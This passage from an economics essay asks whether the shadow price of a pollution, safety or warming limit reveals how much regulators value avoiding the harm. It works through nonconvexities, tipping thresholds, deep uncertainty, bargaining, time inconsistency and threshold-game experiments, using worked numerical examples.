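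The factory shows the problem with treating an unused allowance as free. Under a limit of 7 units of harm, it installs the filter and causes 5, leaving 2 permitted units unused. By complementary slackness, the limit should then have a price of zero, but at that price the factory would not install the filter and would cause 10 units. The limit is binding in the sense that it changes what the factory does, even though the factory's harm is below it.

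Electricity markets face this problem in practice, because a generator is either running or not, and starting it is expensive. *Efficient market-clearing prices in markets with nonconvexities* (2005) solves it by putting separate prices on the all-or-nothing decisions, alongside the usual price per unit. For the factory, a charge of $0.2 million per unit of harm and a $6 million fee for doing nothing would bring the totals to $8 million for A, $7 million for B and $8 million for C, so the factory would fit the filter. A $60 million fee would have the same result, so the fee's size is poor evidence of how bad anyone thinks the pollution is.

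### When marginal damage equals the tax at the worst outcome

Pollution can also make a problem nonconvex without any indivisible equipment. Suppose a town has 100 workers, who run a power station and a laundry and sell the output of both at $1 a unit. Each power worker produces one unit of electricity. Each laundry worker washes one unit of clothes when the air is clean, but the soot from each unit of electricity reduces that output by 1%.

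If the workers split equally, they produce 50 units of electricity and 25 of laundry, worth $75 in total. One more unit of electricity would reduce the 50 laundry workers' total output by half a unit, so the marginal damage is $0.50. Economists usually recommend a tax equal to marginal damage, known as a Pigovian tax. With a tax of $0.50 per unit, a power worker earns $0.50 after tax, the same as a laundry worker, so nobody gains by changing jobs.

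The marginal conditions all hold, but the town could not have divided its workers worse. If everyone worked at the power station, or everyone at the laundry, output would be worth $100. With x power workers, output is

x + (100 − x)²/100,

which has zero slope at x = 50 because that is its lowest point.

William Baumol and David Bradford showed in 1972 that if pollution harms its victims enough, the economy's set of production possibilities can become nonconvex, as Murty recounts in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities* (2006). A Pigovian tax can then satisfy the marginal conditions at an outcome that is not even the best among nearby outcomes. An analyst who sees a tax equal to marginal damage therefore can't assume that the government compared the alternatives and chose the best.

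In the same year, David Starrett found a related problem with markets for pollution rights. Kenneth Arrow had suggested that such markets could make up for the lack of a price on pollution. But a victim's losses are limited, because a laundry, for example, can always close. At any positive price, the laundry would profit most by closing and selling an unlimited number of rights to pollute it. At a price of zero or less, polluters would want more rights than anyone would sell. So no price balances supply and demand.

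Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, reply that the failure comes from the kind of market Starrett assumed, not from pollution itself. In their model, people trade shares of the limited capacity of air and water to absorb waste, so nobody can sell unlimited rights. *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* likewise denies that harmful side effects have any special connection with nonconvexity. Murty accepts Boyd and Conley's argument for natural resources in fixed supply, but not for pollution that firms can keep adding to. Her remedy combines prices with quantities, and Murty (2010) presents a later version of it.

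Boyd and Conley's reply removes one obstacle to setting up a market, but it doesn't restore the inference from price to value, because damage can still level off once the victim has gone. If the town's laundry closes, an extra unit of soot does it no further damage. A marginal damage of zero would then be accurate, but it wouldn't measure what the laundry was worth.

### Thresholds in the harm

Ecologists have found many systems that violate the convexity economists often assume when they model nature. In *The Economics of Non-Convex Ecosystems*, Dasgupta and Mäler (2003) explain how accounting for this nonconvexity changes the analysis. A typical nonconvex system can settle into more than one state and may flip between them when it crosses a threshold.

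In a hypothetical example, a lake would receive 100 tonnes of phosphorus a year from farms without controls. Reducing the inflow to h tonnes costs $100 × (100 − h)² a year. If the inflow ever exceeds 80 tonnes, algae take over and destroy a fishery worth $2 million a year. The council knows this and sets a limit of 80 tonnes.

The limit costs $40,000 a year and has a shadow price of $4,000 a tonne. Relaxing it by one tonne would save $3,900 and lose the fishery. The shadow price would be the same whether the fishery were worth $100,000 or $2 billion a year, because the council would set the same limit and the farms would face the same costs.

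The limit does reveal something about the size of the jump, provided the council considered looser limits and rejected them because of the damage. Let T be the threshold, C(h) the cost of control, D(h) the gradual damage that phosphorus does at any level, and J the extra loss from crossing. Staying at T is better than going to some higher level h only if

J ≥ [C(T) − C(h)] − [D(h) − D(T)].

This must hold for every h above T, so the lower bound on J is the largest value the right side can take. If there is no gradual damage, the bound is the full $40,000 that the council would save by abandoning control. If each tonne also does $1,000 of gradual damage, the best alternative to the limit is 95 tonnes. It would save $37,500 in control costs and add $15,000 of gradual damage, so the council must value avoiding the jump at $22,500 a year or more. Neither calculation gives an upper bound on J.

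The shadow price can still be used here to put an upper limit on the value of avoiding gradual damage. If the council considered going below 80 tonnes and declined because of the cost, it must value avoiding the gradual damage from another tonne at no more than about $4,000. That figure excludes the value of avoiding the catastrophe, so it is not the full value of protecting the lake, although many people would read it that way.

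A change in costs could reveal more. If phosphorus control became 49 times as expensive, staying at 80 tonnes would cost $1.96 million a year and still be worthwhile. At 51 times, it would cost $2.04 million, and a council with no other reason to protect the lake would let in the full 100 tonnes. The total cost at which the council switched would show the value of the fishery, but the shadow price at that point, about $200,000 a tonne, would not.

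Restoring the lake may cost far more than keeping it clear. Suppose the lake clears again only when phosphorus falls to 40 tonnes, a pattern called hysteresis. The council would then have to spend $360,000 a year instead of $40,000 until the lake recovered, if it recovered at all. In a book they edited on the same subject, Dasgupta and Mäler warn that a mistake in managing such a system may cost much more than the manager expects. They give the example of the Gulf Stream, which might flip as melting glaciers add fresh water to the sea.

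This gives the council a reason to stay some distance below the threshold. Mäler (2008), in *Sustainable Development and Resilience in Ecosystems*, treats an ecosystem's ability to withstand shocks as insurance against flips, and as an asset whose value economists can define. Suppose heavy rain sometimes washes extra phosphorus into the lake, and the council sets a limit of 75 tonnes, where the shadow price is $5,000. If one more tonne would raise the yearly chance of a permanent flip by 1 in 10,000, the limit implies that a flip would cost about $50 million. That is the present value of a fishery worth $2 million a year forever, at an interest rate of 4%.

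Random shocks restore the marginal inference because they turn a jump in damage into a gradual rise in the probability of that damage. The implied loss depends heavily on how much the council believed an extra tonne raised this probability. If it believed the increase was only 1 in 100,000, the same limit and the same shadow price would imply a loss of $500 million. If nobody knows where the threshold is, the council may not have a probability to use in the calculation.

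Even with a probability, the marginal condition can hold at more than one phosphorus level. In a healthy lake, marginal cost and marginal damage are equal at 75 tonnes. Once the lake has flipped permanently, extra phosphorus does no more damage to the fishery, so a council that ignores other damage has no reason to control it. Marginal cost and marginal damage are then equal at 100 tonnes, where both are zero. The shadow price after the flip is therefore zero, however much the fishery had been worth.

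A warming limit just below one known threshold would support the same inference as the limit on the lake, but the climate seems to have many thresholds. Sureth and colleagues cite an assessment of 15 or 16 known parts of the climate system that could tip, of which 4 or 5 are likely to do so at 1.5°C. If many thresholds lie at different temperatures and crossing each adds a modest loss, total damage may rise almost smoothly, and a marginal price becomes more informative. If crossing one of them would cause most of the damage, the price at 1.5°C or 2°C depends mainly on whether that threshold lies just above the limit, and the evidence on where such thresholds lie is often highly uncertain.

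## Deep uncertainty: limits set because the harm cannot be priced

The council could infer the cost of losing the lake from its phosphorus limit because it had at least a rough probability to use. Under deep uncertainty, that calculation isn't possible, because experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on a list of what might happen. A government may then set a limit because it has no damage estimate to weigh against the cost.

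Jack Pezzey, an economist at the Australian National University, applies this argument to climate change. Damage a century from now depends partly on how people behave, and he argues that no reliable laws exist for modeling that behavior. He would rather base carbon prices on the marginal cost of meeting physical targets that society has agreed on, which he says avoids "the illusion of optimality".

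On this view, the government chose a limit because it lacked a price for the harm, so anyone who infers a valuation from the limit has the reasoning backwards. An analyst who calculates the limit's shadow price and presents it as the missing price adds no new information about the harm. Massachusetts derived its pollution prices this way in 1990.

### The cost of precaution

Sureth and colleagues propose limiting pollution to the level beyond which economists can no longer estimate the damage, even using probabilities. Beyond that level is a "domain of ambiguity", where the probability of a catastrophe is too large to ignore but unknown. Below the limit, the planner weighs costs against estimated damage as usual.

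They don't want the limit to hold at any cost. The planner should first compare welfare under the limit with welfare at the level she would choose without one, counting only the costs and damage she can estimate. The difference is the cost of precaution, which is zero if she would have stayed below the region anyway.

Suppose a depot stores a toxic liquid. For stores of up to 50 tonnes, engineers have good records of leaks and the injuries they cause. Nobody has ever seen a leak from a larger store, and the engineers can't say how the cloud would behave. When the depot holds z tonnes, one more tonne brings a yearly benefit, after subtracting the harm they can estimate, of

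$1,000 × (80 − z).

On these figures, the best amount with no limit is 80 tonnes. A limit of 50 tonnes has a shadow price of $30,000 a tonne, and the precaution costs $450,000 a year, which is the total net benefit of the 30 tonnes given up.

An incomplete damage estimate makes this cost look higher than it is. If the engineers had overlooked $10,000 of ordinary harm per tonne, the best amount would be 70 tonnes and the limit would cost only $200,000 a year. Sureth and colleagues expect real studies to overstate the cost, because such studies leave out damage that nobody has quantified.

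Sureth and colleagues' test is whether the cost of precaution exceeds what society would pay to stay out of the region, so it still requires a valuation. They accept this, but think society's willingness to pay cannot be measured accurately. They leave the decision to politics and warn that it may be ad hoc and inconsistent over time. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exceed the limit, who must argue that precaution costs far too much or that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

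In this test, willingness to pay means the total amount politicians would pay to stay out of the region altogether. If they see the figures and keep the limit for the sake of safety, staying out is worth at least $450,000 a year to them. They don't need a view on what avoiding one more tonne is worth. Suppose that at a second depot the next tonne brings a net benefit of $4,000 × (65 − z). A limit of 50 tonnes also costs $450,000 a year there, but its shadow price is $60,000 a tonne, twice the first depot's. The test treats the two depots alike, but an analyst who used shadow prices as valuations would conclude that the politicians cared twice as much about the second.

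A limit of this kind should change with the evidence. If tests showed how leaks from 60-tonne stores behave, the region of ambiguity would begin at 60 tonnes and the limit could rise, even if costs stayed the same and nobody had changed their mind about how bad a leak would be. A moderate change in the cost of storage would not move the limit.

### The guardrail approach and a reply

Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, argue that governments set their warming targets roughly this way. Some prominent economists, using models that maximize expected welfare, had concluded that the world should accept about 3.5 to 4°C of warming. Governments instead asked how to avoid the most extreme damage and whether they could do so at an acceptable cost. Stern and his coauthors call this the guardrail approach and compare it to the legal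 alcohol limit for drivers. More than 190 countries could agree on a target without first agreeing on damage estimates, discount rates or probabilities.

They call the approach lexicographic because it first rules out paths with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe and then compares the rest. But they also require that avoiding the catastrophe cost only a moderate amount, a condition that a planner who gave safety true lexical priority would not add. The guardrail is closer to a moral constraint that can be overridden when respecting it becomes too expensive, and nobody has said how expensive that is.

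Stern and colleagues' account of how the target changed fits two explanations. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, reported much greater risk at 2°C than at 1.5°C, and governments moved toward the lower figure. That makes sense if the limit marks the edge of a danger zone. But Stern and colleagues add that cheaper technology helped make stricter targets affordable, so governments were probably considering cost as well.

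Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021), replying to an earlier version of the paper, object that such a target is a political decision. The first Trump administration had no target, so its target-based carbon price would have been zero. Even for a fixed target of staying below 1.5°C, estimates of the carbon price needed run from $135 to $5,500 a ton, partly because the price depends on technologies that nobody yet sells commercially. They also object to calling this price a social cost of carbon (SCC), because it "takes no account whatsoever of benefits". A brief that Stern and Stiglitz helped write for the Roosevelt Institute (2022) nevertheless calls it a "target-consistent SCC".

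The critics are right about the name, and their objection supports the view that the price of a limit is not a valuation. They are less convincing when they point out that the US government's estimates of the social cost of carbon, from hundreds of thousands of model runs, vary less than target-based prices do. Those runs reflect only the uncertainty built into the models, and Stern and colleagues are worried about uncertainty that nobody knows how to model.

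Damage estimates are also open to political pressure. The Trump administration greatly reduced the official social cost of carbon by using a 7% discount rate and ignoring damage outside the United States. Aldy and colleagues think the change was never widely accepted because it departed from standard economics, which provides a protection that a purely political target lacks.

### Several probability distributions and no single price

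Decision theorists have proposed ways to choose without one agreed set of probabilities. The earlier example of the plant where safety costs $100/p a year can show how these methods affect the price. The planner values each life at $10 million, but scientists now disagree about how many people a disaster would kill, and the expected number ranges from 100 to 10,000 depending on the model.

| Expected deaths per disaster | Value of avoiding a disaster | Best ceiling | Value per life implied by a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 |
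|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 billion | about 1 in 3,200 | $100 million |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| 10,000 | $100 billion | about 1 in 32,000 | $1 million |

An analyst who tried to infer the value of a life from a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 could get any figure from $1 million to $100 million.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that people facing this kind of uncertainty prefer one option to another only if it is better under every distribution they consider possible. The planner would then reject a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, because a tighter one is better under every model. But she couldn't rank any two ceilings between about 1 in 3,200 and 1 in 32,000. The tighter of the two is worth its cost if a disaster would kill 10,000 people, but wastes money if a disaster would kill 100.

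Being unable to rank two ceilings is different from being indifferent between them. Tightening the ceiling from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 costs another $1 million a year. If the planner were indifferent, a subsidy of $1,000 would persuade her to tighten it. But even $100,000 wouldn't, because the models would still rank the two ceilings differently.

Bewley also assumed that people keep their current arrangement unless an alternative is clearly better. If the current ceiling is 1 in 10,000, the planner will tighten it slightly only if that costs less than $1 billion per disaster avoided, and relax it slightly only if that saves more than $100 billion per additional disaster. The shadow price of $10 billion is therefore only one point in her interval of prices. She would keep the same ceiling even if safety became nearly ten times cheaper or nearly ten times more expensive.

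Bewley's planner resembles the earlier one, who counted $2 billion per disaster below the ceiling and $50 billion above it, but the two would respond differently if the rule had started at 1 in 20,000. The earlier planner would relax it to 1 in 10,000, since the extra safety costs more than she thinks it is worth. Bewley's planner would keep it at 1 in 20,000, where the shadow price is $40 billion, four times the price at 1 in 10,000, and would do so only because the rule started there.

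Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different rule in 1989. The planner finds each option's worst expected result under any of the probability distributions considered, then picks the option for which that result is best. According to Stern and colleagues, this rule lets the planner use ordinary expected value where probabilities are reliable and something close to a worst-case rule where they are not.

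At the plant, the worst distribution is always the one with 10,000 expected deaths, so the planner chooses a ceiling of about 1 in 32,000. There is now a single price, $100 billion per disaster. An analyst who divided it by the middle estimate of 1,000 deaths would conclude that the planner valued a life at $100 million. The planner values a life at $10 million, and the factor of ten comes from her caution about the models.

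The rule gives a single price only if the same model is worst at every ceiling near the planner's choice. Suppose the scientists who expect 100 deaths per disaster also believe that the plant's everyday fumes kill one person a year, whatever the risk of a disaster. At ceilings looser than about 1 in 9,900, the model with 10,000 deaths per disaster has the higher expected death toll. At tighter ceilings, the model with the fumes does, and under that model further tightening isn't worth its cost. The planner therefore stops at about 1 in 9,900. The shadow price there is $9.8 billion, which is not her valuation under either model.

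### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Even a planner with a single probability distribution may not get a usable price from it. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem, under which the expected value of a little more protection can be infinite.

The theorem concerns how much people today should give up to provide one more dollar of consumption in an uncertain future. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Economists often assume that if people have a tenth as much to consume, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to them. Suppose climate change has a 1% chance of reducing consumption to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance of reducing it to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance of reducing it to a thousandth, and so on without end. These outcomes add to the expected value of the future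 dollar as follows:

0.01 × 100 = 1
0.001 × 10,000 = 10
0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100

Each outcome is ten times less likely than the one before but makes the dollar 100 times more valuable, so the terms grow and their sum is infinite. A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls this slowly. If each outcome were a thousand times less likely than the one before, the terms would shrink and the sum would be finite.

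Weitzman argued that learning does not remove the fat tail. Researchers have only limited data for estimating how widely outcomes vary, so they must allow for the possibility that the true spread is larger than it appears. Averaging over all possible spreads makes extreme outcomes much more likely than they would be if the spread were known.

A cap on losses makes the value of a future dollar finite, but that value then depends on the cap. If consumption can never fall below a hundredth of today's level, the future dollar in the example is worth about $13 now, before any discounting. With a floor of a thousandth it is worth about $123, and with a floor of a ten-thousandth about $1,223. Weitzman tied his cap to a parameter resembling the value of a statistical life, and showed that the expected value grows without bound as that parameter rises. The value of the damage from a tonne of carbon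 dioxide depends on the cap in the same way if the tonne still does harm in the worst outcomes. Its price then depends mainly on how bad the worst outcome could be, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He later explained that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as fat tails. Another reply is that the problem disappears if the risk grows slowly enough and the discount rate is high enough. Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Stern and colleagues report that Weitzman thought no plausible discount rate would solve the problem. The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that if the value of an extra dollar is capped, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as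 much spending as a fat-tailed one.

The theorem does not justify inferring a valuation from an actual warming limit. If the expected damage from one more tonne were infinite at 2°C, a planner who believed the calculation would keep tightening the limit as long as its shadow price was finite. A government that stops at 2°C may have a cap in mind, may not be calculating expected values at all, or may believe that the worst outcomes become impossible below the limit. Stern and colleagues are close to this last position, since they want governments to choose among paths whose possible losses are bounded. On that view, the shadow price is the cost of the last step in removing the tail, and that cost could be quite small.

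### Limits on something easier to measure

Planners who can't price a harm often can't observe it directly either, so they limit a measurable proxy for it. For the stability of an ice sheet, which can't be observed directly, a proxy is the amount of ice lost, which satellites can measure. Sureth and colleagues propose setting the limit at the value the proxy is expected to have when the system tips, minus a safety margin. The margin is wider when the proxy is less reliable and when society is more averse to risk, and planners should revise it as they learn more.

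The shadow price of such a limit is a price per unit of the proxy, which may be a poor guide to the harm. The radiative forcing (trapped heat) from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide fades over time, but the warming lasts. Coppens and Venmans find that a limit on forcing in 2100 therefore creates a spurious reason to postpone emissions cuts. The same tonne can have a different price today under a limit on forcing than under a limit on temperature, even if both lead to the same warming in 2100.

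An estimated probability is also a proxy. The plant's ceiling applies to the engineers' estimate of the risk, because nobody can observe a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. At that ceiling, the last bit of safety costs $10 billion per disaster avoided, according to the estimate. The actual cost per disaster avoided depends on how the estimate is wrong.

| Error in the estimate | Actual yearly risk | Marginal cost per disaster actually avoided |
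|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Every risk is five times higher than estimated | 1 in 2,000 | $2 billion |
| Omits an earthquake risk of 1 in 1,000 that the plant can't reduce | about 1 in 900 | $10 billion |

If the plant instead meets the ceiling by switching to a more optimistic model, the money it spends on the new model prevents no disasters.

A safety margin raises the price further. Suppose the regulator will accept an actual risk of 1 in 10,000 but fears that the engineers underestimate risks by a factor of five, so she sets the ceiling on their estimate at 1 in 50,000. At that ceiling, the plant spends $5 million a year and the shadow price is $250 billion per estimated disaster. If research later shows that the estimates were accurate, she can relax the ceiling to 1 in 10,000, and the shadow price falls to $10 billion, a twenty-fifth of its former level. It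 falls because she has learned more about the estimates, while the actual risk she will accept stays the same.

### Whether avoiding ambiguity is itself a valuation

A critic can reply that by paying to stay out of a region of ambiguity, a planner puts a value on staying out. Coppens and Venmans, who assume that every target rests on such a valuation, add that even if damage comes from tipping points, expected damage rises gradually when the location of those points is uncertain. The random rainfall at the lake also made expected damage rise gradually.

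The reply is partly right. Politicians who keep the depot's limit for safety's sake, after seeing that it costs $450,000 a year, have shown that staying out is worth at least that much to them. Anyone who says that precaution is acceptable only at a moderate cost has also admitted that some total cost would be too high. But the argument about tipping points requires probabilities for where they are, and under deep uncertainty people don't agree on those probabilities.

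The planner may also value avoiding unknown odds, separately from avoiding the harm. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. Suppose someone would pay $45 for a bet that wins $100 if they draw red from the first urn, but only $35 for the same bet on the second, and would pay the same amounts to bet on black. The $10 difference is a real valuation, but it isn't evidence of how many red balls the second urn contains. The difference would disappear if someone opened that urn and counted 50 of each color.

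Part of the $450,000 could be a payment of this kind. If tests showed that leaks from large stores behave just like leaks from small ones, the politicians would no longer have a reason for the limit. The tests would have changed their uncertainty about the harm from a leak without changing the harm itself.

The reply also assumes that the planner can rank any two options. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule she can, so her choice can reveal a valuation, though that valuation includes her caution. Under Bewley's theory, her refusal to change a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 means only that no alternative looked better under every model. If that refusal showed a valuation of $10 billion per disaster, her equally firm refusal to change a ceiling of 1 in 20,000 would show a valuation of $40 billion, although she would be the same person with the same beliefs.

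## Political commitment: limits set by bargaining and for credibility

Most of the planners discussed so far decide alone and care only about harm and cost. Governments usually have to negotiate a limit with people who want a different one, and they also use limits to influence what companies and other governments expect. Either practice can produce a limit whose shadow price matches nobody's valuation, even if everyone involved has a clear valuation and knows the costs.

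### Agreeing on a number without agreeing on why

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people settle legal disputes by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, leaving their deeper principles out of the discussion. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) adds agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which people accept while disagreeing about much else.

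In 1992, climate negotiators promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, without saying how much warming was dangerous. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 gave a figure of 2°C, and a year later in Cancun negotiators added that this might have to be lowered to 1.5°C, as Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) recount in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*. Governments did not have to agree on what avoiding a tonne of emissions is worth to make either the 1992 promise or the later temperature targets.

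In an invented example, three parties govern a country whose factories put 100,000 tonnes of waste into a river each year. The first thousand tonnes cost about $1 a tonne to cut, and the marginal cost rises by $1 with each further thousand. The farmers' party thinks avoiding a tonne is worth $2 to the country, the doctors' party $10 and the anglers' party $60. So the parties would choose cuts of 2,000, 10,000 and 60,000 tonnes respectively.

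After long talks, they agree to cut the waste by a quarter, or 25,000 tonnes. The shadow price of the limit is $25 a tonne, which matches none of the three valuations.

The cut costs $312,500 a year, an average of $12.50 a tonne. The farmers and the doctors each think it is worth less than that, so both would prefer no limit to this one. They accept the limit because the anglers agree to vote for a farm road and a clinic, which together cost $1 million a year and which the anglers consider a waste of money.

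### Whether $25 is a collective valuation

The country might still have a valuation distinct from those of the parties. But there are several ways to combine three valuations into one, and they give different answers.

| How to combine the valuations | Value of avoiding a tonne |
|---|---|
| Majority vote between any two limits | $10 |
| Average of the three | $24 |
| Sum of the three | $72 |

Under majority rule the doctors' preferred cut wins, because the farmers will join them against anything stricter and the anglers against anything looser. Adding the parties' figures would be appropriate if each party had counted only the harm to its own supporters, since everyone downstream benefits from the same clean water.

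The $25 is close to the average only by coincidence. The parties settled on a quarter because it sounded fair. If the factories had initially discharged 40,000 tonnes, a quarter would have been 10,000 tonnes, and the shadow price would have been $10.

A collective valuation should also guide the next decision. Suppose the cost of every cut halves. A planner who valued a tonne at $25 would now cut 50,000 tonnes. We can't tell from the original deal whether the coalition would keep its quarter, which would lower the shadow price to $12.50, or reopen the talks, with a result that depends on who needs whose votes that year.

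Someone could object that the coalition has the authority to decide for the country, so its decisions are the country's judgement. Fankhauser takes this view of the Paris temperature goals, which he considers more legitimate than any estimate of the social cost of carbon. By contrast, Wake Smith, a lecturer at Yale University, writes in a Bloomberg Law opinion piece that there is little science behind the choice of 1.5°C and 2°C, "which is why they are such round numbers", and that policymakers chose them to push a reluctant world into acting.

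The two views are compatible. Governments can have the authority to set a limit, and good reasons to set it somewhere near 2°C, without having compared 2°C with 1.9°C or 2.1°C. Their authority makes the limit legitimate, but it doesn't make the limit's marginal cost a valuation, especially if the negotiators never discussed that cost.

### Limits that governments will later want to relax

Even a government whose members all agree may have reason to adopt a limit that it would later prefer to break. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but once people have built, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People who foresee this build there, and the government then pays for the protection. A law against building on the flood plain would have prevented both the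 construction and the expense.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan at the start is no longer the best once people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a well-informed policymaker who considers all the future effects of each decision may do worse than she would by following a rule. When she decides about the dams, the houses are already there, so she has no reason to consider how her decision affected the choice to build them. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on the conflicts of interest that lead to bargaining.

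Limits on pollution have the same problem when compliance takes years of investment. Suppose a government values avoiding a tonne of emissions at $50. Ten steelworks could each avoid a million tonnes by building clean furnaces now, at $30 a tonne. If they wait, the same cuts will cost $80 a tonne in ten years. The government announces a limit on emissions that will take effect then. The steelmakers realize that if none of them builds, meeting the limit will cost more than the government thinks it is worth, and the government will relax it. So none of them builds, and the country loses a net benefit of $20 a tonne on ten million tonnes.

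The government can avoid this by passing a law that is very hard to change. Nine steelworks then build clean furnaces. The tenth fails to because its contractor goes bankrupt, and it asks for an exemption. Making it comply would cost $80 million and prevent $50 million of harm.

On those figures alone, the government should grant the exemption, but other industries are about to decide whether to invest in another five million tonnes of cuts, also with a net benefit of $20 a tonne. If the exemption convinces them that the law is weak, they will not invest, and the country loses $100 million. The government therefore refuses, and would have refused at any cost up to $150 a tonne.

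An analyst who saw the refusal would conclude that the government values avoiding a tonne at $80 or more, when the true figure is $50. The government accepts the other $30 a tonne in cost to preserve its credibility. An analyst who looked only at the nine clean furnaces would find a marginal cost of $30, which also differs from the government's valuation.

### Appointing someone stricter

Central banks face a version of the problem. In Kydland and Prescott's model, inflation reduces unemployment only if it is higher than people expected. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation is worth $4 billion a year in extra employment, and the marginal harm from inflation rises by $1 billion with each point. A central banker who takes expectations as given will raise inflation to 4%, where the marginal harm equals the marginal gain. People learn to expect 4%, so the country ends up with 4% inflation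 and unemployment no lower than it would have been with stable prices.

The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments could reduce this problem by appointing a "conservative" central banker, someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If she thinks the marginal harm rises by $4 billion per point instead of $1 billion, she stops at 1%. She needs no rule, because she herself considers low inflation best. Rogoff didn't want her to care only about inflation, since she would then do too little to protect jobs after an unexpected event such as a jump in oil prices.

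The government with the steelworks could do the same by handing the decision to a regulator who values avoiding a tonne at $90. She would refuse the exemption at $80 without considering credibility, and steelmakers who knew her views would build their furnaces in time. If a war raised the cost of compliance to $200 a tonne, she would relax the limit, which a rigid law would not allow. But she would also refuse an exemption at $70 in a case that set no precedent, when the government would rather she granted it.

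Her decisions reveal her valuation in the ordinary way, and with enough of them an economist could estimate the $90 as accurately as they could estimate the Environmental Protection Agency's cut-off for asbestos. But the government chose her because her valuation differed from its own, so the estimate would be wrong as a measure of what the government or the public values.

### A known threshold and an uncertain one

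Governments also use limits to coordinate with each other. A country may be willing to cut its emissions if others do, and with a clear number, all of them know how much they have to cut together. Experiments suggest this can work very well, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for emissions cuts, and another €20 that they could not spend on chips. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid every group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

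The players first proposed a target for the group and announced non-binding pledges of how many chips they would each buy. They then bought their chips at the same time, without seeing what the others did.

In one version, everybody knew the threshold was 150 chips. If each player bought 15, each went home with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. In the other versions, a computerized wheel set the threshold after the purchases, at random from a range centered on 150.

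Whether a selfish player should buy an expensive chip depends on how wide the range of possible thresholds is. If the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, one more chip within that range raises the chance of reaching it by 1 in 20, which is worth €15 ÷ 20, or €0.75, to the buyer. Every chip also pays €0.05, so the total is €0.80, less than the €1 the chip costs. With a range of 145 to 155, the total is €1.55. Buying is no longer worthwhile when the range is wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

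| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more chip within the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the 150th chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one of 30 groups had any chance, and its chance was 7%. Behavior changed at almost exactly the width the theory predicted, which is unusual for experiments of this kind.

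The companion paper by Barrett and Dannenberg also reports a game with no threshold, in which groups bought 49 chips on average. Groups bought 77 when the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was known to be 150. An uncertain threshold therefore led to more effort than no threshold, but far less than was needed to avoid the danger. In a separate experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Players did especially badly when they didn't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, which is closer to what climate negotiators face.

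### What the experiments imply about a clear number

The known threshold worked because any group that fell short would suffer a loss, imposed by nature or, in this case, by the experimenters. That made the pledges believable. A player who expected the others to buy 135 chips would save less than €1 by buying 14 instead of 15, but would lose €15.

A target that people choose for themselves doesn't have this effect. When the threshold lay between 100 and 200, players could choose their own target, and they most often proposed 200, the only total that guaranteed safety. Each player would have had €30 left after buying every chip. But there was no penalty for missing the target itself, and most players bought either ten chips or none.

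If the experiments are a guide, a precise 2°C limit can't by itself make an uncertain danger clear, and governments would have to add their own penalty for exceeding it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and uses trade restrictions for enforcement. If the players facing the widest range of possible thresholds had been able to agree that everyone would lose €15 unless the group bought 200 chips, each would have had the same reason to cooperate as in the game with a known threshold. The results may not carry over to governments that negotiate every year, because the players were students with small sums at stake, equal resources and only one chance to play for real. Repeated meetings could help governments build trust, but differences in wealth could make it harder for them to agree on shares.

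In an earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the threshold harmed cooperation in a way that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not. This helps explain how a limit can be useful to people who disagree about damage, since once the loss is clearly large enough to be worth avoiding, they only need to know where it begins.

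As with the phosphorus limit on the lake, we can infer very little about the loss from the price. Lowering the known threshold from 150 to 149 would save the group €1 but cost it €0.50 in payments, so the shadow price is €0.50 a chip, whether missing the threshold costs the group €150 or €1,500.

### Carbon prices charged and carbon prices required

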